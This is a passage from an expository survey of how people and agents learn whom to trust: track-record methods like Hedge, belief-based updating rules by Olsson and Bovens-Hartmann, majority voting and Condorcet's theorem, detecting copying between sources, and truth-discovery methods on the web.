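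After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, how often the others consulted a person correlated at about 0.81 with how many of the 1,200 claims that person had judged correctly. It correlated less strongly with the person's average squared error, at about −0.53 (negative because a lower error is better). Pooling all the urns into one at the start of each round, a simple form of shared reputation, helped the community find its best members sooner.

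The difference between the two correlations may arise because agents add balls according to who was closer, regardless of how much closer. For example, two people might lean the same way on every claim and be right 75% of the time, but one always claims certainty while the other always says 75%. The certain person wins three comparisons in four, even though his average squared error is higher (0.25 versus 0.19). Hedge avoids this problem if the agent uses squared error as the loss, because a confident mistake then adds more loss than a hesitant one.

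Consulting others also improved the agents' scores, most of all in the early rounds. Douven and Kriegeskorte attribute the smaller gains later to "dead wood", people who won a place in the urn by a lucky answer and never lost it. Their measure of the improvement is generous, however, because each round is scored after the truth is known, using the better of the agent's own answer and that of the person consulted. Consulting someone can therefore never lower the agent's score. An agent who had to choose between the answers beforehand would gain less.

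### Learning from an expert or from experience

Agents can often learn from their own experience as well as from a source. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who can attend to only one of these at a time. The learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. An expert who knows the best action faces the same choices, and the learner can see the expert's payoffs but not which actions the expert takes.

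In each round, the learner calculates how much each kind of evidence is expected to reduce his uncertainty about which action is best, and learns from the kind that reduces it more. This expected reduction is called *mutual information*. It is zero for even a perfect expert's winnings if the best machine would pay out the same way wherever it stood in the row, because the winnings then don't help the learner find it. But if the payouts depend on which machine is best, a few of the expert's results may identify it.

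The simulations used 500 possible worlds with 50 actions each. Where the expert's results were uninformative, the learners correctly relied on their own experience. Where the worlds differed slightly, learners who chose between the two kinds of evidence had losses 12% and 8% lower after 2,000 rounds than learners who used only one kind. Where the expert's results nearly revealed the answer, losses after 500 rounds were 99% lower than those of learners who ignored the expert.

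These learners knew that the expert was good. Jarne Ornia and colleagues then tried an expert who chose the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In worlds where a good expert would have been informative, learners who assumed he was skilled kept making large losses. Other learners estimated the expert's habits from his results, in effect working out his track record without being told when he had chosen well, and came to rely on their own experience instead.

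This method depends on two assumptions: the expert cannot invent results, though he may choose them badly, and his habits do not change. Even if both hold, an expert who deliberately chooses misleading results often enough can leave a trusting learner confidently wrong.

### When the outcomes are missing or uncertain

Von Sydow and colleagues argue that outcome-based updating, strictly speaking, requires outcomes that are known with certainty. People infer even a pregnancy from a growing belly, and later a baby, rather than observing it directly. An agent who checks a source against other evidence has to trust that evidence, and he may then ask how he knows it is reliable. Von Sydow and colleagues accept that the policy still makes practical sense, because a test of unknown quality obviously differs from an outcome that people can know by ordinary standards.

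An agent can still use an imperfect check to compare sources if the check's errors are unrelated to theirs. Suppose the check is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. A source that is right 80% of the time will then match the check on 74% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time will match it on 58%. The better source still scores higher, though the agent needs more questions to detect the difference. Errors that the check and the source share are a bigger problem, because the agent counts them as correct answers. For example, a newspaper will seem to have an excellent record to someone who checks its stories against a website that copies them.

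When outcomes are missing, standard Hedge does not change its weights. Chuang, Zhu and Rogers (2024), in *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning*, propose a variant that still learns in these cases. It assigns each source a loss proportional to the share of trust held by the sources that disagree with it, so a source loses weight when it contradicts trusted sources.

They tested the variant with three sources who sorted fruit into two kinds, each using a slightly different boundary. These boundaries made the sources right about 95%, 86% and 67% of the time. With no outcomes, the algorithm gave 76% of its trust to the second-best source, because he always agreed with at least one of the others. With outcomes on a quarter of the trials, it gave the most trust to the best source. The participants in the experiment ranked the sources the same way. A modest number of outcomes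 may therefore be enough to correct the bias towards the majority.

### When records cover different questions

A record of past answers is evidence about future ones only if the questions are alike. Alice Huang gives the example of a company that has succeeded with electric cars and now plans to build electric helicopters. Its record with cars is some evidence that it will succeed with helicopters, but it is hard to say how much.

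A more reliable source can have a worse track record than a less reliable one if it answers harder questions. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist, for example, may work only on extremely difficult questions. Suppose a scientist is right on 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, and four-fifths of her questions are hard. A less able colleague is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and four-fifths of his are easy. She is better at both kinds, but her overall record is 75% and his is 84%.

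Sources can also deliberately inflate their track records. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how forecasters can improve their scores by choosing easier questions. One remedy is to make everyone answer every question. Another is to fill in the community's median forecast for any question a forecaster skips, so that skipping brings no advantage.

An agent who cannot set the questions can keep a separate count for each kind of question. Each count then has fewer outcomes, and even with ten it is hard to tell a good source from a fair one. So he must choose between a long record on mixed questions and a short one on the right questions. Neither record protects him from a source that behaves well in order to cheat later. For example, Jøsang and Ismail mention the sellers of a fake painting on eBay, two of whom had earned good ratings partly through honest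 sales.

### When everyone follows the best records

Huang's main objection applies even if records are complete, accurate and public, and everyone answers the same question. In Huang's simulation, a community of scientists tries to find out how often a coin lands heads. The six possible answers range from never to always in steps of 20%. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates her beliefs, with an amount of random error that depends on her ability. She also predicts the next toss, and everyone can see how well her past predictions have scored.

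In one version, the scientists rank each other by track record but rely only on their own tosses. A scientist's standing in the community soon correlates strongly with the accuracy of her beliefs. In the other version, each scientist also moves her beliefs towards the average of the top-ranked scientists. Some listen to the top 5% and others to as many as half. Over 600 runs, the scientists in the second version had less accurate beliefs on average, and their standing predicted their accuracy much less well.

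After a few tosses, the best records are partly due to luck, but everyone else adopts the opinions of the people who hold them. Longer records do not correct this, because by then the scientists largely agree and their scores are almost the same. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 72% will still have a better score than someone who says 70% about 16% of the time after 2,100 tosses.

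Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. Standing was also a good guide to accuracy by then, but became less so once they began to adopt each other's views. When half of the scientists chose their informants at random, accuracy and the reliability of standing as a guide to it both improved, but by less. Waiting is not always possible, because outcomes can be expensive to obtain. And although choosing informants at random helps the community, no individual scientist has a reason to listen to people with poor records.

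Other simulations give more encouraging results, including a model by Bruner and Holman. Huang's explanation is that its agents learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of those they have consulted. They choose almost at random for a long time, so early luck has less effect on whom they end up consulting. They can also learn how many people to listen to, which is fixed for each agent in Huang's model.

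Douven and Kriegeskorte's agents benefited from sharing reputations, even though sharing might seem likely to spread early luck faster. This is probably because their answers never changed. An agent could consult others about a claim, but it always gave its own original answer when consulted, so the community's opinions stayed as varied as they were at the start. In Huang's model, by contrast, scientists pass on what they have absorbed from one another, and their records increasingly measure the opinions they hold in common.

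Hedge does not protect against this. Its guarantee still holds if the sources copy each other, but it only ensures that the agent does nearly as well as the best source, which may do worse than it would have if the sources had worked alone. A community that wants both good track records and the benefit of listening could ask its members to write down a forecast before hearing anyone else's, and score them on that. The forecast would have to rest on each member's own evidence, which is hard to arrange once members have been talking to each other for years.

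## Trusting a source for saying what seems plausible

A juror who hears a stranger testify about a crime has no track record to go by and may never learn what happened, but he can judge how well the testimony fits what he already believes. *Belief-based updating*, also called expectation-based updating, is the policy of using this comparison to revise trust in a source, raising it when a report seems likely and lowering it when a report seems unlikely. The same report also changes the hearer's belief in the claim. If someone tells him that the earth is flat, he should think a flat earth very slightly more probable and trust the speaker a good deal less.

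### Olsson's rule

The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this idea into a rule, which Merdes and colleagues set out and test. The hearer gives the claim a probability *b*. He does not know the source's reliability, so he spreads his trust over every possible value *x* from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and *t* is the average. When the source affirms the claim, he makes two changes:

new belief = *t* × *b* / [*t* × *b* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*)]

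new weight on *x* = old weight × [*x* × *b* + (1 − *x*) × (1 − *b*)] / [*t* × *b* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*)]

The first line is Bayes' rule with the hearer's average trust in place of a known reliability. The second line gives more weight to a possible reliability if it made the report likely. The denominator in both lines is the overall probability of hearing the report.

Suppose the hearer gives a claim a probability of 0.20. He started with a uniform prior on the source's reliability and has seen one correct report, so his trust in the source is a Beta(2,1) distribution with a mean of 0.67. The source now affirms the claim.

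1. The probability of the report was 0.67 × 0.20 + 0.33 × 0.80 = 0.40.
2. The new belief is 0.133 / 0.40 = 0.33.
3. The hearer halves the weight on perfect reliability (0.20 / 0.40) and doubles the weight on perfect anti-reliability (0.80 / 0.40). With the values in between adjusted the same way, average trust falls from 0.67 to 0.58.
4. If the source affirms the claim again, the hearer uses the new figures. Belief rises to 0.41 and trust falls to 0.54.

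A hearer who kept his trust fixed at 0.67 would have reached 0.50 after the second report. The hearer who updates his trust moves less because he has begun to doubt the source.

How much a report changes trust depends on how sure the hearer already was. At a belief of 0.50, the report does not change trust. At a belief of 1, the rule reduces to counting hits and misses, as in the previous section, so outcome-based updating is the special case in which the hearer knows the answer. Locke's king of Siam was close to that case. If the ambassador had told him eight true stories and no false ones, the king's trust would have been 0.90. If the king thought there was one chance in a thousand that water could become solid, the story about the ice should have lowered his trust to 0.82, almost exactly as much as a proven falsehood would have.

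### Bovens and Hartmann's rule

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, whose randomisers appeared earlier, have a different idea of a bad source. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser who affirms the claim with probability *a*, whatever the truth. The hearer's trust *r* is the probability that the source is the perfect kind. After an affirmative report:

new belief = *b* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*] / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*]

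new trust = *b* × *r* / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*]

With *r* at one-third and *a* at one-half, the source's next report has a 0.67 chance of being correct, as in the example above. If the hearer again starts with a belief of 0.20, one report raises it to 0.33, and the chance that the source's next report is correct falls to 0.58. Olsson's rule gives the same figures.

Trust rises under this rule whenever *b* is greater than *a*, meaning the claim is more likely to be true than a randomiser is to make it. An improbable claim can therefore raise trust if it is specific enough. For example, if *b* is 0.20 and *a* is 0.10, trust rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

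Merdes and colleagues use an urn to explain the difference between the models. Under Olsson's rule, the hearer draws balls to find out whether the urn is mostly red or mostly blue, but he doesn't know how uneven the mixture is and may even be confusing the two colours. Under Bovens and Hartmann's rule, the urn holds balls of only one colour, but he can't be sure that a ball he draws came from it. If a source says yes, then no, then yes, its answers are compatible with many levels of reliability in Olsson's model. In Bovens and Hartmann's original model, the source must be a randomiser, and the hearer should return to what he believed before hearing the answers.

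### Ten reports in a simulated world

Hahn and colleagues tested Olsson's rule by simulation in their 2018 paper, and Merdes and colleagues later added Bovens and Hartmann's. In each run, the program set a claim as true or false, and a source then made ten reports about it. The source's reliability and the base rate (the share of claims that were true) each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gave 441 combinations with 1,000 runs each. The agents following these rules began with a belief of 0.50 and an average trust of about two-thirds. The program compared them with an agent whose trust stayed at 0.66 and with one who knew the source's true reliability.

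The two updating rules gave almost identical results, and neither did much better than fixed trust. When the source was clearly reliable, agents using Olsson's rule did slightly worse than agents with fixed trust.

None of these agents coped with sources who were usually wrong. Olsson's rule allows for such sources, but the agent can judge them only by their reports and his own belief. Suppose the claim is true and a consistent liar denies it. An agent who starts with a belief of 0.50 in the claim and a trust of 0.67 in the source lowers his belief to 0.33. The second denial fits this new belief, so his trust rises to 0.70 and his belief falls to 0.20. Each further lie seems to him to confirm the earlier ones. He could avoid this by starting with a trust of 0.50, but under Olsson's rule he would then learn nothing from any source.

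Von Sydow and colleagues later followed agents for 50 rounds, with a source that was right 66%, 80% or 90% of the time. Among isolated agents, those who updated their trust in the source did slightly better than those who kept it fixed, judged by how close the average belief came to the truth. The updaters would have compared less well on squared error, because their beliefs varied more. The researchers also expect fixed trust to do better in the long run. An agent who always treats a source as 66% reliable will, given enough reports, settle on the truth whenever the source is right more than half the time. Updaters are not guaranteed to do so, and if they talk to one another they can split into opposed camps.

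### What knowing the base rate changed

In a second set of simulations, the agents knew the base rate and used it as their starting belief. Knowing the base rate helped most when nearly all claims were true or nearly all were false. After ten reports, agents using Olsson's rule had an average trust close to the source's real reliability. Their errors with anti-reliable sources were noticeably smaller than those of agents with fixed trust or agents using Bovens and Hartmann's rule. If 95% of claims are true and a source keeps denying them, the agent has good reason to suspect the source.

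Their beliefs about the claim improved much less than their trust did, and errors stayed high over large parts of the range. When the source was very reliable and the base rate extreme, Olsson's updaters did worse than the other agents, and worse than they had without knowing the base rate. Merdes and colleagues found that the updaters then behaved much like an agent who ignores the reports and answers with the base rate.

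The table shows how this happens to the hearer who starts at 0.20. It gives his belief in the claim after a source has repeatedly affirmed it.

| Reports in favour | Fixed trust (0.67) | Olsson, step by step | Bovens-Hartmann, step by step | Olsson, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
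| 20 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 | 0.84 |

Under Olsson's rule, the hearer's belief in the claim rises over the first six reports, while his trust in the source falls. After the sixth report, his trust drops just below 0.50, so he counts the seventh yes as evidence against the claim, which lowers his trust further. After twenty reports, he is almost certain that the claim is false and the source is a liar, even if the claim is true and all twenty reports were correct. The Bovens-Hartmann hearer avoids this error because his trust can never fall below the level he would give a randomiser. His belief passes 0.50 after the fourth report, and from then on each yes raises his trust.

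### Order effects

The two Olsson columns of the table use the same starting beliefs, so the difference between them comes entirely from taking the reports one at a time. After the first report, the hearer's belief in the claim and his trust in the source are linked, because the source is probably good if the claim is true and probably bad if it is false. A hearer who updates step by step keeps only a probability for the claim and a separate distribution for his trust. This loses the link, so he gives the next report the wrong weight.

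The order of the reports also starts to matter. Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.50 in a claim and Beta(2,1) trust in a source, and then hears three reports from that source for the claim and three against. His belief ends at 0.56 if the favourable reports come first and at 0.44 if they come last, but it should be 0.50 either way. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives the correct belief for a model of this kind and finds that, for a given starting point, it depends only on the number of reports of each sort from each source.

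An agent can remove the order effects by considering all the reports together. With Beta(2,1) trust the calculation is short, since the likelihood ratio for the whole set is

(reports in favour + 1) / (reports against + 1)

Merdes and colleagues accept that this is the correct Bayesian method, but they don't think it solves the problem. They object that, in practice, the agent must either foresee every report he might receive or remember every past report and redo the calculation when a new one arrives. Their deeper objection is that he never really learns whom to trust, because no matter how much evidence arrives, his final belief in the claim depends on the trust he began with.

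The formula confirms them. Suppose that the claim is true and the source is right 80% of the time. After a hundred reports, about 80 of them in favour, the likelihood ratio is 81/21, or 3.9, and it approaches 4 as more reports arrive. An agent who started at 0.50 will therefore end up at about 0.80, although someone who knew the source's reliability would have been practically certain long before. The agent remains unsure because the reports fit two explanations equally well: the claim is true and the source is right 80% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is wrong 80% of the time. The agent prefers the first explanation by four to one only because the Beta(2,1) prior made a reliability of 0.80 four times as probable as one of 0.20.

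This limit comes from the evidence, so a better calculation would not remove it. An agent who could rule out anti-reliable sources beforehand would have only one explanation left for the reports, and they would soon convince him. The objection is also weaker if the source goes on to make other claims, because the trust the agent has built up on the first claim affects how much he believes the next.

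### Why unlimited evidence may not bring agreement

The statistician Leonard Savage argued that a Bayesian who does not rule out the truth will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. This suggests that two such people who see the same evidence will end up agreeing, even if they started with different beliefs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this agreement depends on both people being certain how the evidence relates to the truth.

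They describe a university president deciding on a promotion. The head of department has told her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. She would be impressed if the candidate had three papers in it, and more impressed by five. If the candidate had 2,000, she would begin to doubt what she had been told about the journal. Similarly, inspectors who found nuclear residue at three sites would suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they found it everywhere in the country, they would suspect that their instruments were faulty. In both cases, enough evidence of the same kind makes people question its source.

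Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a very small doubt about a source can cause a substantial disagreement. Suppose two people read thousands of reports from one source on one claim, and 80% of the reports support it. The first reader began almost sure that the source was right 80% of the time. He would expect these reports if the claim were true, so he becomes practically certain of it. The second reader began almost sure that the source was right 60% of the time, so the reports surprise him. Either the claim is true and the source's reliability is 80%, which is 20 points from his estimate, or the claim is false and its reliability is 20%, which is 40 points away.

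He had considered both explanations very unlikely, so his conclusion now depends on how much more unlikely he had considered the second. If his doubts shrink with the square of the distance, the first explanation is four times as probable as the second. Starting from 0.50, he ends at 0.80, no matter how slight his doubts were to begin with. If his doubts follow a bell curve, which falls much faster, then the slighter they were, the closer the probability of the first explanation gets to 1, and the two readers come to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this division holds in general, with agreement being fragile when large errors about the source are rare but not extremely rare.

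Their result concerns the very long run. When doubts about the source are slight, the two readers' beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. People who share a lot of evidence may therefore agree for practical purposes, even if they would disagree given unlimited evidence.

Doubt about the source can also make a reasonable person look unreasonable. If a signal becomes ten times rarer both when the claim is true and when it is false, its likelihood ratio stays the same, so someone who trusts it completely should react to it as before. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) proves that an agent who breaks only this requirement still follows Bayes' rule, but is uncertain about how the signal came about.

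### How people revise their trust

Experiments suggest that people revise belief and trust together. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave volunteers short texts in which, for example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. One group of 99 rated how convincing the claims were, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who made them. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. When the experiment was repeated with 79 people recruited online, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 2.2 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.7.

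The falls suggest that people treat some speakers as anti-reliable, which Olsson's model allows but Bovens and Hartmann's does not. However, participants first saw each claim without a speaker, and may have assumed that it came from someone ordinary. Learning that it came from an addict would then remove support the claim had seemed to have, even if participants didn't treat his word as evidence against it.

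Other volunteers rated the speakers. An expected claim raised a speaker's rating by about half a point in both the first study and its repeat. An unexpected claim lowered it by 1.1 points in the first study but by only 0.2 in the repeat, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect. In a last experiment with 416 people, Collins and colleagues never mentioned reliability. Each speaker made an expected or an unexpected claim and then a neutral one, such as that a certain yacht would win a regatta. Participants rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher when it followed an expected claim, so they had apparently formed a view of the speaker without being asked to.

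In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people about an imaginary economist who was certain that the British stock market would crash within six months. Before hearing her forecast, participants gave a crash an average probability of 0.29. Afterwards they thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. When two more economists made the same forecast, trust in the first one recovered, though she had said nothing further. People can evidently reinterpret an earlier report, which an agent who updates step by step and keeps only running totals cannot do.

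Trust can also spread from one source to another. Chuang and colleagues, whose "delusional" version of Hedge penalises a source for contradicting trusted ones, tested in a second experiment whether people do the same. For five rounds, 77 students saw the right answers along with the advice of three advisers, one always right and two always wrong. For the next 95 rounds they saw only the advice. In one group, one of the two discredited advisers now always agreed with the good one, and students came to rate him as more accurate, knowledgeable and trustworthy than the other discredited adviser. In the second group, the two discredited advisers agreed with each other, and students rated them about equally. Standard Hedge would have given the two equal weight in both groups, since no outcomes arrived after the fifth round. The students in the first group may have been right to trust the adviser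 more, if his later answers were good, but they couldn't check whether the good adviser was still reliable.

People who never learn whether a source was right can partly rely on their own confidence to judge it. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give more weight to an adviser's agreement or disagreement on questions where they feel sure of their own answer. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes, shown for about a sixth of a second, held more dots. They stated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser, and could then change their answer. Half of them never learned whether they had been right, but still valued the more accurate advisers and those whose expressed confidence matched their accuracy.

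Some rough figures show why confidence helps. Volunteers were right about 71% of the time on this task. Suppose someone feels sure about half the questions and gets 90% of those right, but only 52% of the rest. When he feels sure, his own answers are as good as the 90% accurate check in the previous section, so he will agree with an 80% accurate adviser 16 percentage points more often than with a 60% accurate one. When he feels unsure, the gap is less than one point. He can therefore tell the advisers apart much sooner by attending mainly to the questions he feels sure about.

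Judging an adviser by agreement works only if the adviser's errors are unrelated to the hearer's. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made those errors related, and when people got no feedback, their trust was distorted in the ways the researchers had predicted. A hearer who judges by agreement overrates an adviser who shares his mistakes, especially when the hearer feels sure of them.

Trusting a source for sounding confident has a similar weakness. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that gives less weight to statements containing words such as "maybe" and more to those containing "confirmed". This weighting helped when confident speakers tended to be right and hurt when they tended to be wrong.

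### When there is nothing else to go on

The best defence of belief-based updating is that people often have no alternative. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of criminal trials, where a court must usually judge witnesses without definite evidence of how reliable they are. Collins and colleagues point out that people hear far more statements that merely seem unlikely than statements they know to be false. Someone who revised their trust only after proven errors would therefore hardly ever revise it.

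An agent always has the alternative of keeping his trust in a source fixed. In the simulations this did about as well as adjusting it and took no effort. The defence therefore has to rest on cases where the agent already knows something useful. Merdes likewise concludes that the strategy can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

The simulations were a hard test because all ten reports concerned one claim, often one about which the agent had no opinion, so his belief and his trust depended mostly on each other. In ordinary life, sources talk about many things, and the hearer knows more about some of them than others. If his trust is again 0.67 and the source denies something he believes at 0.95, trust falls to 0.52, close to the 0.50 that would follow a proven error. If he believes it at only 0.60, trust falls to 0.64. Most of the useful evidence about a source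 therefore comes from claims the hearer was already nearly sure of, provided that he didn't learn them from the same source and that he is right about them. The king of Siam hadn't learned his belief from the source, but he was wrong.

A juror can use this when a witness describes the street where a crime took place. Suppose the witness correctly gives four details, each of which the juror already believed with probability 0.95. The juror's trust in the witness rises from 0.67 to 0.85, and if he had no opinion on who struck the first blow, he should now give the witness's answer a probability of 0.85. But he has learned more about the witness's eyesight and memory than about his honesty, since a liar would also try to describe the street accurately.

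## Trusting what most sources agree on

A juror who has never seen the street where a crime took place cannot check a witness's description of it against his own beliefs. If several witnesses describe the street, he can compare their descriptions instead, and the simplest policy is to believe what most of the witnesses say.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such sources, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the general result that if all the sources are equally reliable, independent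 and right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right increases as the (odd) number of sources grows, and approaches 100%.

If the sources are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Following the majority therefore does harm in this environment, although it helps in the other, and the agent cannot tell from the votes which environment he is in.

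When a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if most sources are wrong, because their wrong answers may differ. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows that the most common answer is the most likely to be true if independent sources are more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. With ten equally tempting wrong answers, sources that are right only 10% of the time just meet this condition, because they give each wrong answer 9% of the time. But some wrong answers are often more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

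### Shared causes of error

Sources who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they have heard the same witness or learned the same methods. Suppose the evidence is sound in nine trials out of ten, and each juror is then right 75% of the time. In the tenth trial a convincing witness lies, and each juror is right only 25% of the time. Each juror is right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of even an enormous jury will be right in only 90% of trials, because adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely when the witness lies.

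A formula from survey statistics, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish, gives the number of independent sources that *N* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two sources' errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. If *ρ* is 0.3, five sources are worth 2.3 independent ones and a thousand are worth 3.3.

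Correlations can be much higher than that. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three language models judge how the events in prediction markets had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time because the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. On the Colombian questions, the majority of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of those questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

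### Copying, and how to detect it

If five news outlets print the same wire report from an agency that is right 70% of the time, they provide only as much evidence as one source. A reader with no prior opinion should give the story a probability of 0.70. If he mistakes the outlets for five independent sources, he will give it 0.99. His expected squared error will be 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by ignoring the news.

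Now suppose that three other outlets, each also right 70% of the time, investigate separately and contradict the report. A reader who counts outlets sees five against three and gives the wire report a probability of 0.84. The real count is one against three, so he should give it 0.16.

An agent can sometimes detect copying from shared mistakes, as a teacher does when two exam papers contain the same odd error. A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so independent sources often share true answers but seldom share false ones. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use this difference to calculate the odds of copying. Suppose that sources err 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Each true answer that two sources share then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and each false answer they share multiplies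 the odds by 40. Each question they answer differently divides the odds by five.

In one example, five sources, A to E, list where five computer scientists work. Only A is right about everyone. D and E copied from C, and E made a further error.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
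| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote is wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. C and D share three false answers, so an agent who knew the truth and started from even odds would be practically certain that one had copied the other. He would put the probability of copying between A and B at only 0.06. If he ignores D and E, a majority of the remaining sources is right about Dewitt and Halevy, but they give three different answers for Carey. A has the best record on the other four researchers, so he can follow A on Carey.

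But he needs to know which answers are false. If he starts by assuming that the majority is right, C and D seem to share only true answers, while A and B seem to share two false ones. He then gets odds of copying of 78 to 1 for A and B, who are independent, and only 2.5 to 1 for C and D. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava therefore work in rounds, using their current estimate of the true answers to look for copying, then using what they find to revise that estimate. They also reduce the weight of a copier's vote instead of removing it, since a copier may have found some answers independently.

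### Estimating reliability from agreement

An agent who never learns the truth can still use the sources' agreement on many questions to estimate how reliable each one is, and then give the better ones more weight instead of just counting votes. The classic method is the Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The full version estimates how often each source mistakes one answer for another, for every pair of answers. A simpler "one-coin" version gives each source a single reliability.

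Elsaesser, Everaere and Konieczny, in *Voting-based Methods for Evaluating Sources and Facts Reliability*, use an example that shows how such methods work. Four sources name the capitals of Australia and Brazil. Two say Canberra and Brasilia, one says Sydney and Brasilia, and one says Sydney and Rio de Janeiro. The one-coin model handles them as follows:

1. **Start.** Assume that every source is right 80% of the time.
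2. **Guess the truths.** Bayes' rule gives Brasilia a probability of 0.94, because three sources support it and one doesn't. Canberra and Sydney tie at 0.50.
3. **Score the sources.** Each source's new reliability is the average probability of its answers. This is 0.28 for the source that said Sydney and Rio, and 0.72 for each of the others.
4. **Reweight.** With these reliabilities, Canberra rises to 0.87 and Brasilia to 0.98.
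5. **Repeat** until the numbers stop changing.

The next round gives Canberra a probability above 0.999, which is far too confident for four sources and two questions. The method uses its guesses to score the sources and then uses those scores to support the guesses, so it can assign very high probabilities even with small samples. It does better with more questions. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) simulated 13 independent sources with accuracies from 30% to 92%. Over 160 questions, the Dawid-Skene model found the right answer 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote.

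If the agent starts by assuming that each source is 20% reliable instead of 80%, the same steps lead to Sydney and Rio, with every source's reliability reversed. Both solutions fit the answers equally well, just as repeated reports from one source fit both an honest source and a liar in the previous section. **These methods all depend on good sources outnumbering bad ones, or at least outweighing them.** The agent cannot tell from agreement alone whether they do, so he has to assume it or check some of the answers.

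### Truth discovery on the web

Computer scientists call the wider problem *truth discovery*. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as estimating the reliability of sources and the correctness of their claims together. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues tested such methods on data people would expect to be accurate. They collected stock prices and related figures from 55 websites, and flight times and gates from 38.

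The sites disagreed about 70% of the items. For only 70% of items, more than half of the sites that gave a figure gave the correct one, and for over 10%, the correct figure was not the most common. Truth-discovery methods found the correct value for 96% of items on average, but none was consistently best. Adjusting for copying between sites could reduce accuracy if the estimates of which sites had copied were wrong. For stocks, Li and colleagues took the majority view of five well-known financial sites as the truth, so an error shared by most of those sites would have counted as correct.

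In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied the idea on a much larger scale at Google. They estimated the reliability of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites using 2.8 billion facts, such as people's nationalities, that their software had extracted from the web.

A wrong fact in this collection could be the website's mistake or the extraction software's. In one example, four pages say that Barack Obama is American, two say he is Kenyan and two don't mention his nationality. Five extraction programs misread some of the pages and together produce twelve results for each country. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues therefore estimated the reliability of the programs as well as the pages. With the misreadings removed, the count is four pages to two, and their model gives "American" a probability of 0.995.

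The resulting trust scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also judged 85 of 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 to be trustworthy, though only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twelve of the 100 failed because too many of their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, can earn a high score by stating that each film is in Hindi, which doesn't show that it is right about anything difficult.

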